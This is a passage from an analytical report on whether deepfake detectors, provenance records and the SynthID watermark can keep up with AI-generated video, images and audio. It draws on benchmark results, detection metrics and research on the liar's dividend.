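# Deepfakes, Detection and Provenance: Can Defenders Keep Up with Synthetic Media?

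## The argument that fakes outpace detection

A deepfake is an image, video or audio clip made or altered with AI to pass for a real recording. The word dates from late 2017, when a Reddit user with the handle "deepfakes" released pornographic videos with celebrities' faces swapped in (Raza, *The Deepfakes We Missed*, 2026). It now also covers cloned voices, altered lip movements and whole scenes generated from a written description. A generator is an AI model that produces synthetic images, video or audio. A detector is a classifier that estimates, from a file's content alone, whether the file is synthetic.

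The forensics researcher Siwei Lyu (2025), in *2026 will be the year you get fooled by a deepfake*, observed that a few seconds of audio are now enough to make a convincing voice clone, and that fake videos no longer show the flicker and warping around the eyes and jaw that once gave them away. Many researchers believe that detectors will not catch up with generators, and that this is due more to the structure of the contest than to the skill of the people on either side.

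### Measuring a detector

A detector usually gives each file a score, and its operator picks a threshold above which a file counts as synthetic. Suppose a detector scores four fakes at 0.95, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.40, and four authentic files at 0.60, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. It flags three of the four fakes at a threshold of 0.5, so its true positive rate, the share of synthetic files it flags, is 75%. It also flags one of the four authentic files, so its false positive rate, the share of authentic files it flags, is 25%. A threshold of 0.35 would catch every fake and still flag only one authentic file.

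Both rates change with the threshold, so researchers often report AUC ("area under the curve"), which does not depend on it. AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random fake as more suspicious than a random real file. The eight files above form sixteen pairs of one fake and one real file. The fake scores higher in fifteen of them, so the AUC is 94%. Guessing would give 50%, and a perfect detector would give 100%.

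A detector can score well and still be one that few people could use. If 100 of every 10,000 uploads to a platform are fake, a detector with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5% will correctly flag 90 fakes but also flag 495 genuine uploads.

### The forger's side

The first argument for the forger is that a fake can be run through every public detector before it is released. If a detector catches 95% of a generator's output and attempts are independent, a single clip has a 5% chance of getting through. With 20 versions of the clip, the chance that at least one passes is 64%, and with 60 it is 95%. The forger posts the one that passes and discards the rest. People who build detectors now plan for such an opponent. *On Improving Robustness of Deepfake Image Detectors* (2026), for example, assumes attackers who have the best open or commercial generators and apply the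 best known techniques for misleading a classifier. A defender can reduce the forger's advantage by keeping a detector private or limiting the number of queries, but then outsiders cannot easily test it either.

A detector must also cope with generators that did not exist when it was trained. It learns the statistical traces in its training examples, and a new family of generators may leave different ones. Social platforms make detection harder still by compressing and resizing files, which distorts faint traces. In *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media*, Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues (2026) call generalization across generators the field's central open challenge. In *Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection*, Hasan, Saha and colleagues (2026) found that many leading detectors perform markedly worse on fakes made with recent methods.

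Worse for the defender, a detector can help to improve the fakes. Many early deepfakes came from generative adversarial networks, which train two networks against each other. The generator turns random numbers into an image. The discriminator receives a mixture of generated and real images and gives each a probability of being real. After each round, the training procedure adjusts the discriminator so that it separates the two groups better, and adjusts the generator in whatever direction would have raised the discriminator's score for its images. In symbols, the discriminator D maximizes, and the generator G minimizes, the quantity

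E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

where x is a real image, z is the random input and E is the average over many examples. In the ideal case training ends with the discriminator reduced to guessing.

A discriminator is essentially a detector, so anyone who has a published detector, with its internal parameters, can put it in the discriminator's place and train a generator until its output passes. In *Deep Fakes*, the legal scholars Chesney and Citron (2019) quote the forensics researcher Hany Farid predicting that forgers would "start building into the deepfake ways to break the forensic system". The argument is a little weaker for newer diffusion models, which learn to rebuild an image from noise, step by step, because the basic method needs no discriminator. With these models, beating a given detector is an extra task that the forger has to take on deliberately.

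Attackers and defenders also face different stakes. In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup transferred $25 million after a video call on which every other participant was synthetic. One such success pays for many failed attempts, while a defender who stops 99 such calls out of 100 still loses the money on the one that gets through. Gazis and colleagues add that generating a fake costs less than thoroughly authenticating a file. The argument that one success is enough fits fraud better than propaganda, because a political fake usually has to spread and convince many people before it achieves anything, and any of them may check it.

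### The defender's side

Defenders have some advantage in moving second, because a forger has to commit to a finished file before they choose how to examine it. A forger who beats today's public detectors can't tell from that whether the file will also beat private ones, or the tools of three years from now. Investigators can re-examine an old file when a better detector appears or when they obtain the generator that probably made it, and the answer may still matter to a court or a historian. But later detection comes too late for a voter who saw the clip on the eve of an election, or for a bank clerk with the caller still on the line.

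Defenders can also combine detectors that rely on different traces. *Multi-Backbone Self-Supervised Ensembles for Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes a system built on six speech models that caught every participant-generated fake in a detection challenge. The correlation between two of the models was 0.52, where 1 would mean that the second added nothing to the first. The paper infers from this that fooling all the models at once is substantially harder than the odds of fooling any one of them would imply. The inference rests on one team's controlled conditions, and 0.52 is still considerable overlap, but it does show a difficulty that the forger's simple pre-release test leaves out.

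Evidence outside the file can also expose a fake. In 2018 someone altered a picture of Emma González, a survivor of the school shooting in Parkland, Florida, so that she appeared to tear up the US Constitution. In the original she was tearing up a shooting target. Chesney and Citron point out that the fake was quick to check because the genuine image was already in wide circulation, and that journalists were already following the story. Many people believed the fake anyway. Still, evidence from context and source, such as footage from a second camera or a call back to a known number, does not become weaker as generators improve. Gathering it takes time, however, and some alleged events have no other witnesses.

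### When both sides invest more

Money and talent are flowing into generation and detection alike, so it matters which side gains from growth in both. The offense-defense balance describes whether a technology makes attack or defense easier for the same effort. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked how this balance shifts as investment rises. One of their models concerns software flaws. A system has N flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds and patches D, each at random. The attacker can expect to end up with

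A × (N − D) / N

usable flaws, as long as neither side has found them all. Take a system with ten flaws and two sides that make equal efforts. If each finds two flaws, the attacker has 1.6 to use. If each finds five, the figure rises to 2.5. At eight it is back to 1.6, and at ten it is zero. Growth helps offense at first and defense later.

Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in ground invasions and give four conditions that together suffice for it:

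- *Local defense superiority:* an attack fails at any point that the defender covers fully.
- *Defensive saturation:* with enough investment, the defender can cover every point.
- *Gap exploitation:* at some lower level of investment, the attacker can find a point with weak cover.
- *Aggregative success:* the attack as a whole succeeds if it succeeds somewhere, and fails if it fails everywhere.

They do not discuss deepfakes, so applying their work here takes some guesswork. Suppose each combination of a generator and a way of processing its output counts as a point of attack. Gaps clearly exist, and a fraudster needs only one. Local superiority is less certain. A defender who has studied a generator closely may catch nearly all of its output, but not if that output becomes statistically the same as real recordings. Saturation looks least likely, because the list of generators keeps growing.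 The software model assumes no new flaws appear during the contest, and they expect defense to win in the long run only if defenders find flaws faster than new ones arrive.

Detection from traces therefore looks more like missile defense, which Garfinkel and Dafoe treat as a probable exception. A ship cannot surround itself with a solid wall of interceptors, so larger arsenals on both sides continue to favor the attacker. If the comparison holds, more spending by both sides will not give detectors the advantage. A defense with only a few points to cover, such as the main makers of generators or cameras, would have a better chance of saturation. However, the model covers only a single round and so leaves out the repeated rounds of the contest over deepfakes.

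### The liar's dividend

Deepfakes can also make people doubt genuine recordings. Chesney and Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit a person gains by dismissing a genuine recording as fake. They argued that this benefit grows as the public learns about deepfakes, because people who know that video can be faked are more likely to doubt genuine footage.

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested this in five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants learned of a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had made an offensive or embarrassing remark. All five studies presented the scandals as text, and two also showed some participants the video. In four of the studies, some participants then read a statement, written by the researchers, in which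 the politician falsely called the story misinformation, while for others the politician stayed silent. One version stressed that nobody can tell what is true any more, and another blamed political opponents. Participants then rated how willing they were to support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician.

The lie increased support for the politician when the evidence was text. In the first study, the share of participants who opposed the politician fell from about 44% to between 32% and 34%. Across four studies, the appeal to uncertainty raised support by 0.17 standard deviations and the attack on opponents raised it by 0.21, which are small to medium effects by the standards of political psychology. When the evidence was video, support rose significantly in only one of four comparisons, in November 2022, when the attack on opponents raised it by 0.14 standard deviations. By then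 only 8% of participants had never heard of deepfakes, compared with 22% in the first study.

So denying a real video generally didn't work in 2021 and 2022. It is doubtful that this still holds, because the fieldwork predates today's generators and the one exception came in the later of the two video studies. Schiff and colleagues offer other explanations for that exception, including the election that had just taken place. They also found some evidence that a fact-check can cancel the benefit of a false denial. This makes a detector's false positive rate more important than it first appears, since wrongly flagging a genuine recording gives the person in it a technical basis for denying it.

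### How much the race matters

Some researchers think the contest between fakes and detection matters less than it seems, at least in politics. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, argued this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024). They reviewed all 78 cases in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in that year's elections around the world. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. Some of these were parodies, and in Venezuela journalists used AI avatars to avoid reprisals from the government. For each of the other 39, they estimated that making similar content without AI, for example by hiring a voice actor or a video editor, would cost no more than a few hundred dollars. In one count of misinformation about the US election, cheap fakes, which need only ordinary editing or staging, were seven times as common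 as AI-generated content. Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that demand is what matters, because people accept false material that suits their views even when it is crude.

Later work supports the pattern but not all of the explanation. Wack, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes*, also found that deceptive items are only a fraction of political deepfakes, even during election periods. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) puts more weight on creators' wish to avoid legal and reputational consequences, which would do little to deter an anonymous forger abroad. Cost may also matter more than the review suggests. The man who faked President Biden's voice for a robocall in New Hampshire said the audio took him 20 minutes and cost $1, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* (2024). The difference between $1 and a few hundred dollars matters little to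 someone making a single clip, but it is decisive for someone making thousands, each aimed at a different victim.

Raza agrees that the predicted election disaster did not happen. No documented deepfake video decided a national election in 2024. With few exceptions, journalists, fact-checkers and ordinary users caught the fakes before any detector did. Harm grew largely in areas that Kapoor and Narayanan had expressly set aside. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, counted 13 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025, and scammers now clone voices to deceive families and finance staff. Yet of the 389 detection papers that Raza classified, 71% dealt with video of public figures, while one paper dealt with sexual images that people make of classmates or acquaintances.

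Whether detectors keep up with generators seems to matter most for phone calls, which one person has to judge alone and immediately, and least for prominent political videos, which many people will check. Perfect detection would only partly help with sexual deepfakes, because they harm the person depicted even when everyone knows they are fake.

Lyu expects the main defense to shift from human judgment to technical systems. Detectors look for the traces that generation leaves in a file. Watermarks such as Google DeepMind's SynthID are signals hidden in a generator's output, which matching software can read to identify the output as synthetic. Content Credentials, which follow the open standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), can be attached to authentic media as a signed record of where a file came from and how it has changed.

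## Detectors tested on the video generators of 2026

A video detector looks for traces of generation within single frames, across successive frames, or both. Many generators first produce a small, compressed version of a picture and then enlarge it, and the enlarging can leave a faint regular pattern in the pixels. A face swap leaves a seam where the new face meets the original head. Skin texture may also flicker or drift over time in ways it would not in a recording. A frame-level detector usually scores a sample of frames and averages the scores, while a temporal detector analyzes a run of frames together.

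A detector learns such traces from its training examples, so one that has learned to find seams has nothing to detect in a video made entirely by a generator. *SynthForensics* (Leotta, Sambataro and colleagues, 2026) had to leave two such detectors out of its retraining experiments because they need seams marked in the training data, and fully synthetic videos have none.

A high benchmark score can be weak evidence of forensic skill. In *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?*, Pagon, Shen and colleagues (2026) fitted a linear classifier to the output of a general-purpose video model that had not been trained to spot fakes. They trained the classifier on real videos and fakes from a single generator. Its average AUC over 31 generators was 88.5%, just below the 89.8% of the best specialized detector. But its AUC ranged from 63% to 100% across generators, and tended to be higher when a generator's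 videos resembled the training fakes more than the real training videos. A high average may therefore mostly reflect how many of the test fakes resemble those used in training.

Detectors were already failing outside the laboratory before the current generators appeared. Deepfake-Eval-2024 is a collection of fakes that circulated on social media in 2024. According to the summary in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (Miyachi and Uys, 2026), leading open-source detectors' AUC was 45–50% lower on this collection than on academic benchmarks, and no commercial detector reached 90% accuracy.

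### DF26: people speaking to a camera

*DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026), published in September 2026, tests detectors on clips of a single person addressing a camera, an audience or an interviewer. It uses 271 real clips from public datasets. An AI model described each clip from four of its frames, and seven generators released between July 2025 and March 2026 used the descriptions to produce 2,420 fakes. Four of the generators were commercial (Google's Veo 3.1, Kling 3.0, Grok Imagine 1.0 and Alibaba's Wan 2.6) and three were open-source (Wan 2.2, HunyuanVideo 1.5 and LTX 2.3). The open-source generators made one set of clips from the descriptions alone and another that also started from the first frame of the real clip. All the clips, real and fake, last five seconds and have the same resolution, with no sound or on-screen text, so a detector can't tell real clips from fake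 ones by their length or a logo.

The researchers ran nine recent detectors on Celeb-DF++, a 2025 collection of face swaps and animated faces, and then on DF26, without retraining them.

| Detector | What it analyzes | AUC on Celeb-DF++ | AUC on DF26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFD-FCG | Runs of frames | 94.3% | 49.8% |
| PwTF-DVD | Runs of frames | 92.3% | 63.1% |
| GenD-PE | Single frames | 89.9% | 69.7% |
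| GenD-CLIP | Single frames | 85.2% | 54.2% |
| GenD-DINO | Single frames | 82.6% | 54.7% |
| DFD-HR | Single frames | 81.6% | 63.5% |
| FSFM | Single frames | 79.6% | 52.6% |
| Effort | Single frames | 78.7% | 44.0% |
| ForAda | Single frames | 75.6% | 56.6% |

The detector that led on the older collection came eighth on the new one. GenD-PE, which two of the paper's authors helped to develop, did best on the new collection at 69.7%. Results for individual generators were even more erratic. Effort's AUC on the Grok clips was 13.6%, so it usually rated the fake as less suspicious than the real clip. Reversing its scores would work well on those clips but not on HunyuanVideo's text-only clips, where its AUC was 68.8% without reversal. Someone who doesn't know which generator made a clip therefore can't know whether to reverse the score.

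All nine detectors were trained on FaceForensics++, a 2019 collection of videos with manipulated faces. DF26 therefore tests whether detectors trained on older face manipulations can also detect fully synthetic video, and these nine mostly cannot. This matters to anyone who downloads and relies on one of them, but it does not show that the new videos lack detectable traces.

To separate the two possibilities, Shykula and colleagues retrained GenD-PE on DF26's official statements, a category with only 71 real clips, using fakes from one open-source generator at a time. They then tested it on the casual addresses and studio interviews, where its mean AUC before retraining was 76.0%. Training on HunyuanVideo's fakes raised the mean to 82.3%, with much larger gains on two commercial generators absent from the training data: from 66.5% to 96.8% for Grok Imagine and from 76.6% to 95.6% for Veo.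 AUC on Kling stayed at about 70%. Training on Wan 2.2 instead left the mean almost unchanged at 76.6%, and training on LTX lowered it to 72.3%. Old training data therefore explains much of the failure, but newer data does not reliably fix it, and the experiment offers defenders no way to tell in advance which generator to train on.

The human study used muted clips from DF26 and two other collections. An estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, identified 52.6% of the DF26 fakes, compared with 74.5% and 69.8% of the fakes in the other two collections. They recognized 76.0% of the real DF26 clips and called the other 24% fake. The paper calls 52.6% barely above chance, which slightly understates their performance, since they were more than twice as likely to flag a fake as a real clip. However, they flagged only 25.2% of the clips that LTX made from a real first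 frame, about the same share as for real clips.

Detectors found those same LTX clips relatively easy, with AUCs of up to 83.8%. The opposite was true of Grok Imagine, where people caught 76.5% of the fakes but no detector scored above 66.5% without retraining. People and software seem to pick up different evidence, which is some reason to use both. But DF26 is a small test of a single kind of scene, and its clips are silent, so it doesn't test whether a fake can be detected from the voice or from lips that don't match it.

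### RA-Bench: invented footage of real crises

A forger may also start from a genuine news image and invent what happened next. In August 2026, *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (Liang, Ma and colleagues) tested this case with RA-Bench, a benchmark containing 1,830 real clips of events such as wars, disasters and public emergencies. Nine generators, five of them commercial, produced 16,056 fakes, each from the first frame of a real clip and a description of the scene. Because a real clip and its fakes open on the same image, a detector can't rely much on differences in subject or setting to tell them apart.

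The main test used seven detectors that, unlike those in DF26, target wholly generated images and videos. Their AUCs on earlier public benchmarks had ranged from 67.6% to 98.6%. On RA-Bench, their mean AUC ranged from 43.9% to 57.3%, depending on the generator. When Liang and colleagues set each detector's threshold to give a 5% false positive rate, the detectors caught on average between 2.8% and 7.5% of a generator's fakes. Flagging 5% of clips at random would catch 5%. ForgeLens had the best single result, catching 25.2% of the fakes from one open-source generator.

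General-purpose AI models did only a little better. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest of those tested, had a balanced accuracy of about 63%, which is the average of its accuracy on real clips and its accuracy on fake ones. GPT-5.5 labelled almost every clip as real and caught fewer than 5% of the fakes.

Skyra, a language model specially trained to detect generated video, at first seemed more promising, with a balanced accuracy of 68.5% for one of its two versions. But it receives each frame's time as well as its picture. When Liang and colleagues replaced the times with frame numbers and left the pictures unchanged, its balanced accuracy fell to 54.4%. They found that clips ending at exactly five seconds were unevenly split between real and fake in the data published with Skyra, so it had probably learned to use clip length as a clue. Such a shortcut can inflate benchmark scores for years if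 later benchmarks share it.

Liang and colleagues also simulated what sharing does to a video. For 150 of the events, they re-encoded the real and fake clips, reduced their size and frame rate, and added a news badge. The share of fakes that the seven detectors caught at a 5% false positive rate fell from 5.7% to 2.8%. Skyra and another specially trained language model had caught an average of 46.0% of fakes, but now caught only 1.4% because they labeled nearly everything real. The full treatment, which cuts the video to eight frames a second, is probably harsher than an ordinary upload, but re-encoding alone still reduced the two models' average to 29.9%.

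### Detectors with newer training

The strongest evidence for detectors comes from experiments that train them on up-to-date fakes. SynthForensics, a benchmark first released in February 2026 and later enlarged, pairs real videos of people with fakes from eight open-source generators. Leotta and colleagues trained nine detectors from scratch on four of the generators and tested them on all eight. Four of the detectors averaged an AUC above 99% on new text-to-video clips from the four generators used in training. Seven of the nine averaged between 88% and 99% on the other four generators.

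Despite those averages, three of the four best detectors fell to an AUC of between 75% and 77% on clips that Helios, an unfamiliar generator, made from a starting image. The fourth, AltFreezing, which explicitly models change over time, kept an AUC of 97.9%. The new training also weakened detection of older face manipulations, on which eight of the nine detectors scored only 50–65%. A platform would need to train on both kinds of fake or run more than one detector. These results come from the generators' direct output. In a separate test of 15 detectors that had not been retrained, heavy compression cut the average AUC from 68% to 45%.

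Developers can keep retraining a detector as new fakes appear. BitMind, where Miyachi and Uys work, runs an open competition to support this. Some participants supply fakes and earn more when these fool the current detectors, while others submit detectors that try to catch them. BitMind builds its product from the winning entries. In July 2026, Miyachi and Uys reported their own test of three versions of the product on the same set of videos, including some from Sora 2 and Veo 3.1. The AUC rose from 86.4% for the November 2025 version to 90.4% for January's and 93.6% for April's.

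The two later versions had trained on other output from the same families of generators, so their gains show how fast the system catches up. The November version had not, so its 86.4% may be more encouraging. It suggests that training on recent, varied data transfers to unfamiliar generators much better than training on the face manipulations of 2019, although the test videos differ from those in DF26. The April version also flagged 80.0% of synthetic videos that participants produced more than two months after its release, but that collection contains no authentic videos, so the test could not measure a false positive rate. On the social media videos in Deepfake-Eval-2024, the April version had an AUC of 82.2% but caught only 24% of the fakes at a false positive rate of 1%.

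*Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a report by Microsoft researchers mainly about signed provenance records and watermarks, puts the accuracy of private detectors at about 95% when the generator is known and nobody has altered the file to fool the detector. The researchers present this figure as speculation based on their analyses so far. Both conditions make detection much easier, and a forger who uses a private or modified generator removes the first.

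The second condition fails whenever an attacker alters a file to mislead the detector. Research cited by Young and colleagues found that such attacks often pushed the share of deepfakes caught below 70%, and sometimes below 30%. In BitMind's own test, the strongest attack reduced its image detector's AUC from 96.9% to 69.5%. Defenders can add altered images to the training data. When Microsoft did this, the success rate of attacks by someone without access to the detector's internal parameters fell from 41% to 2%. This result counts against the idea that attackers always win, but Young and colleagues expect the method to stop mainly less sophisticated attackers, and they think detectors alone will never be reliable enough to give high confidence. They also argue that a better detector does more damage when it passes a fake as real, because people trust it more.

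### False alarms when fakes are rare

Even a detector with 95% accuracy in daily use would raise mostly false alarms on a platform where 100 of every 10,000 clips are fake. If it catches 95% of the fakes and wrongly flags 5% of the authentic clips, it raises 95 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so about 16% of its alarms are right.

A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more fakes. Miyachi and Uys report that 24% of fakes were caught and 1% of authentic clips were flagged on Deepfake-Eval-2024. At those rates, the same 10,000 clips would yield 24 correct alarms and 99 false ones, so about 20% of the alarms would be right, and 76 fakes would go undetected.

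Alarms are much more reliable when an investigator examines only disputed clips. If half of those clips are fake, 95% of the first detector's alarms are correct. Detectors are therefore better suited to helping a specialist with a suspicious file than to labelling everything people post.

### Is there a ceiling on detection?

Better training cannot help a detector if synthetic and real videos become statistically identical. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) expressed this as a mathematical limit in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* They derived it for text, but the argument applies to any kind of content.

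The limit depends on the total variation distance (TV) between real and synthetic content, which is the largest difference in how often any property, however complicated, occurs in the two. If a property occurs in 30% of synthetic videos and 10% of real ones, and no other property has a wider gap, TV is 0.2. TV is 0 when the two kinds of content are statistically identical and 1 when they do not overlap.

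Flagging a video amounts to checking whether it has some property. A detector's true positive rate can therefore exceed its false positive rate by at most TV. With a TV of 0.2 and a false positive rate of 5%, even a perfect detector catches no more than 25% of fakes. AUC is the average true positive rate over all false positive rates from 0 to 1, so averaging the highest rates that TV allows gives

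AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

At a total variation distance (TV) of 0.2, the ceiling on detector performance is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02, or 68%. As generators improve, TV shrinks and the ceiling falls toward 50%, regardless of spending on detectors.

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that a detector may have more than one sample to examine. If the samples are independent and come from the same source, small differences add up, so a detector with enough samples can tell the two kinds of content apart unless they are exactly the same. If the total variation distance (TV) is 0.2 for one sample, it is at least 0.87 for 100, which raises the ceiling to at least 99%.

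This reply helps most with an account that has posted dozens of clips, if one person made them all in the same way. It helps less with a single video. A five-second clip may have 120 frames, but they share one scene and neighboring frames are nearly identical, so they add far less evidence than 120 independent pictures would. Movement between frames offers clues that no single frame contains, and a longer video offers more of them. But if TV already measures the distance between whole videos, one video is one sample and the original ceiling applies.

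Nobody has measured the total variation distance (TV) for current generators, but test results give a rough idea of it, because a high AUC is possible only if TV is large. The retrained GenD-PE's AUC of 96.8% on Grok Imagine's clips implies a TV of at least 0.75 between the test's real and synthetic clips. Some of that distance may come from how the researchers collected and processed the files. Even so, the poor results of 2026 seem to be due more to what the detectors had learned than to any mathematical limit. The limit would matter more if generators kept improving, unless their makers kept synthetic content distinguishable by adding a watermark.

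## SynthID: an invisible mark on AI-generated media

Google DeepMind designed its SynthID watermark to be too faint for people to notice. Gowal and Kohli (2023) announced it in August 2023 in *Identifying AI-generated images with SynthID*, as a trial for a limited number of customers using Imagen, one of Google's image generators. It now also covers video, audio and text. The watermark adds to the statistical differences between synthetic and real content, so detecting it need not get harder as the generator's output becomes more realistic.

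### How SynthID marks an image

*SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) explains how the image version works. The generator makes its picture as usual, then a neural network called the encoder slightly changes the pixels in a pattern that depends on the picture. Since the encoder needs only the finished picture, Google can use one system for all its generators, including future ones.

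When someone later submits a file, a second network, the decoder, scores how strongly the file appears to carry the mark. It doesn't need the unmarked original or the prompt. The developers run the decoder on files they know to be marked or unmarked, then set the score threshold for calling a file marked, which determines the false positive rate. They can also have the system give no verdict when a score is too uncertain.

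DeepMind trains the encoder and decoder to work as a pair. Each round starts with an image x, of which the encoder makes a marked copy f(x). A random everyday change τ, such as a crop or compression, then alters both versions, and the decoder g has to tell which one carries the mark. Training minimizes

E[ℓ(g(τ(f(x))), +1) + ℓ(g(τ(x)), −1)], subject to d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε

where ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer, +1 stands for "marked", −1 stands for "unmarked", and E is the average over many images and changes. The condition keeps the mark invisible: d measures the difference that a viewer would perceive between the original and the marked copy, and ε is the most that the developers allow.

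The encoder can also write a payload into the picture. This is a string of bits that might identify the company or generator behind the image. SynthID-O, the version Google offers to partners, has a 136-bit payload. A payload can also help recover a file's lost provenance record.

### Quality, robustness and payload

A stronger pattern survives more editing but is easier to see. A longer payload puts more bits into the same faint pattern, so editing is more likely to corrupt some of them. Developers therefore have to balance image quality, robustness and payload length. StegaStamp, an older method that DeepMind tested for comparison, favors robustness over image quality. Its mark survived added noise and compression in practically every image, but raters found more new flaws in its images than in those of any other method.

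DeepMind relies mainly on people to judge whether a mark is visible. Its staff compare the original and the marked copy side by side, and the developers aim for staff to pick out the marked copy only about half the time, as they would by guessing. Outside raters see one image at a time and look for flaws, as an ordinary viewer might. In the published study, these raters gave 10,000 ratings for each method, and SynthID-O added the fewest flaws.

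Some pictures, such as logos and nearly uniform images, have little room for a hidden pattern, and developers may choose not to mark them. Google's help page *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* lists common reasons for finding no mark, which include too little detail and too small an edit. Small edits are the more serious gap for deepfakes, because changing one number in a photographed document can mislead people as much as inventing the whole picture.

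### What the tests found

Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O and seven other watermarking models on 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard research collection. They applied 30 everyday changes, each at its most severe setting, and set every model's threshold to flag an average of 0.1% of unmarked images. SynthID-O correctly flagged 99.72% of marked images. The next best model, Meta's Watermark Anything, flagged 83.37%.

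| Kind of change, at its most severe | SynthID-O | Watermark Anything |
|---|---|---|
| Color, such as brightness | 100.00% | 84.00% |
| Added noise | 99.96% | 100.00% |
| Overlays, such as text or a logo | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| Lower quality, such as compression | 99.99% | 99.38% |
| Geometry, such as rotation or cropping | 99.97% | 76.04% |
| Several changes combined | 98.06% | 55.96% |
| All 30 changes | 99.72% | 83.37% |

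The gap is widest for combined changes, which probably most resemble what happens when people crop, filter and repost a picture. The payload is more fragile than the mark itself. Under the most severe combinations, the decoder read 89.46% of the payload's bits correctly and got about 14 of the 136 wrong.

These results are strong, especially given that simulated sharing halved the already small share of fakes that the detectors in RA-Bench caught. But DeepMind was testing its own product, and only on still images with the kinds of changes ordinary users make. The figures don't measure how well the mark resists deliberate removal or works in video.

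Two outside reports reach a similar conclusion about the mark's durability, but in less detail. Ars Technica's *Google's SynthID watermark is hard to break* (2026) describes the mark as hard to break but not a solution to AI misinformation. *Le filigrane SynthID de Google est difficile à contourner*, a French report with the same headline, describes it as particularly resistant to editing and compression but limited by poor interoperability between platforms.

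Fact-checkers have had mixed experiences with the tools that read the mark. eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026) reports that a fake photograph of Senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed spread widely in July 2026 until the fact-checking site Snopes found a SynthID mark in it. That same month, Schenk's *Warning* (2026) reported that Google's chatbot Gemini gave contradictory answers about whether a video carried the mark. The errors seemed to arise when Gemini mixed up results within a chat, so they may come more from the chatbot than from the decoder.

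False alarms on genuine pictures are more worrying, because they add to the liar's dividend. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that Google's tool reported five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them said they were not. Google then updated the tool. The evidence that these were false alarms rests partly on the word of the posters, who may not know that someone touched up a photograph with AI. Even a correct alarm does not show that the scene is invented, because SynthID also marks some edited photographs.

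### From Google's own tools to a public reader

Google had marked more than ten billion images and video frames with SynthID by October 2025. By May 2026 the total exceeded 100 billion images and videos, plus 60,000 years of audio, according to *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026). *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (gen-ai.news, 2026) reported that it exceeded 180 billion files by October 2026. OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean internet company Kakao have also adopted SynthID, and Google says that Apple will follow.

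Until recently, a person with a suspicious file had to know which tool to use. Simons (2026), in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*, points out that Gemini could read only the marks from Google's tools, and OpenAI's checking site only those from OpenAI's. In October 2026, Google opened its SynthID Detector site to everyone. It reads the marks of all four companies and, for video and audio, indicates which segments carry a mark. Despite its name, it only reads watermarks and cannot judge unmarked content.

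Google says people make a million verification requests a day across its services. If nearly all those files were unmarked, a false positive rate of 0.1% would produce about 1,000 false alarms a day. Google says false alarms on the site are very rare but has not published the site's error rate.

### Why "not detected" does not mean authentic

The site returns either "watermark detected" or "watermark not detected". A synthetic file can get the "not detected" result because its generator does not use SynthID or because heavy editing has damaged the mark.

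Suppose that 100 of 10,000 files are fake and that 30 of the fakes carry the mark. At the rates in DeepMind's test, the SynthID reader finds about 30 fakes and wrongly flags about 10 of the 9,900 authentic files. About 75% of the files it flags are therefore fake, compared with about 16% for a detector with 95% accuracy. However, the SynthID reader misses all 70 unmarked fakes.

Those 70 are among the 9,960 files the reader reports as "not detected". About 0.7% of these files are fake, compared with 1% before the check, so a clean result barely changes the odds. If an investigator submits only disputed files, half of them fake, and the same share of fakes carries the mark, an alarm is correct 99.7% of the time. A clean result lowers the chance that a file is fake only from 50% to 41%.

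The share of fakes that the reader detects equals the share that carry the mark multiplied by the true positive rate. In the example, raising the true positive rate from the next best method's 83.37% to SynthID-O's 99.72% catches about five more fakes, while doubling the number of marked fakes from 30 to 60 catches about 30 more.

Nobody knows what share of deepfakes carry a mark the site can read, but the list of partners has large gaps. Of the seven generators in the DF26 benchmark, only Google's Veo comes from one of the four companies whose marks the site reads. A prankster may use whichever app is at hand, as the maker of the McConnell image perhaps did, but a careful forger can choose a generator that adds no mark. Marks may therefore be less common among the most harmful fakes than among fakes in general.

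Open-weight generators, whose parameters anyone can download, are the hardest to watermark reliably. Their developers can supply an encoder that adds the mark, but users who run the generator on their own computers can skip it. Other methods build the mark into the generation process, but someone who has the parameters can change that process too. Voss (2026) notes in *Google SynthID Detector Verifies OpenAI and Nvidia Content* that the public detector does not cover most open-source generators. Laws that require marking are easier to apply to a company than to the copies of its generator that people have already downloaded.

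A clean result may do harm if people take it as proof that the media is genuine. Ziv (2026) argues in *Why AI Watermarks and Detectors Could Backfire* that such tools may leave people worse off by giving them false confidence in content marked as genuine. The wording "not detected" helps a little, but "no SynthID mark found" would be harder to misread.

### Can a mark withstand every attack?

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) proved in *Watermarks in the Sand* that, under certain assumptions, an attacker can remove any watermark without seriously reducing the content's quality, even without knowing the watermark's design or secret key. They assume that the attacker can judge whether an altered version of the content is still good enough, and can make small random changes that often preserve quality. They also assume that enough of these changes could lead to practically any other acceptable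 version.

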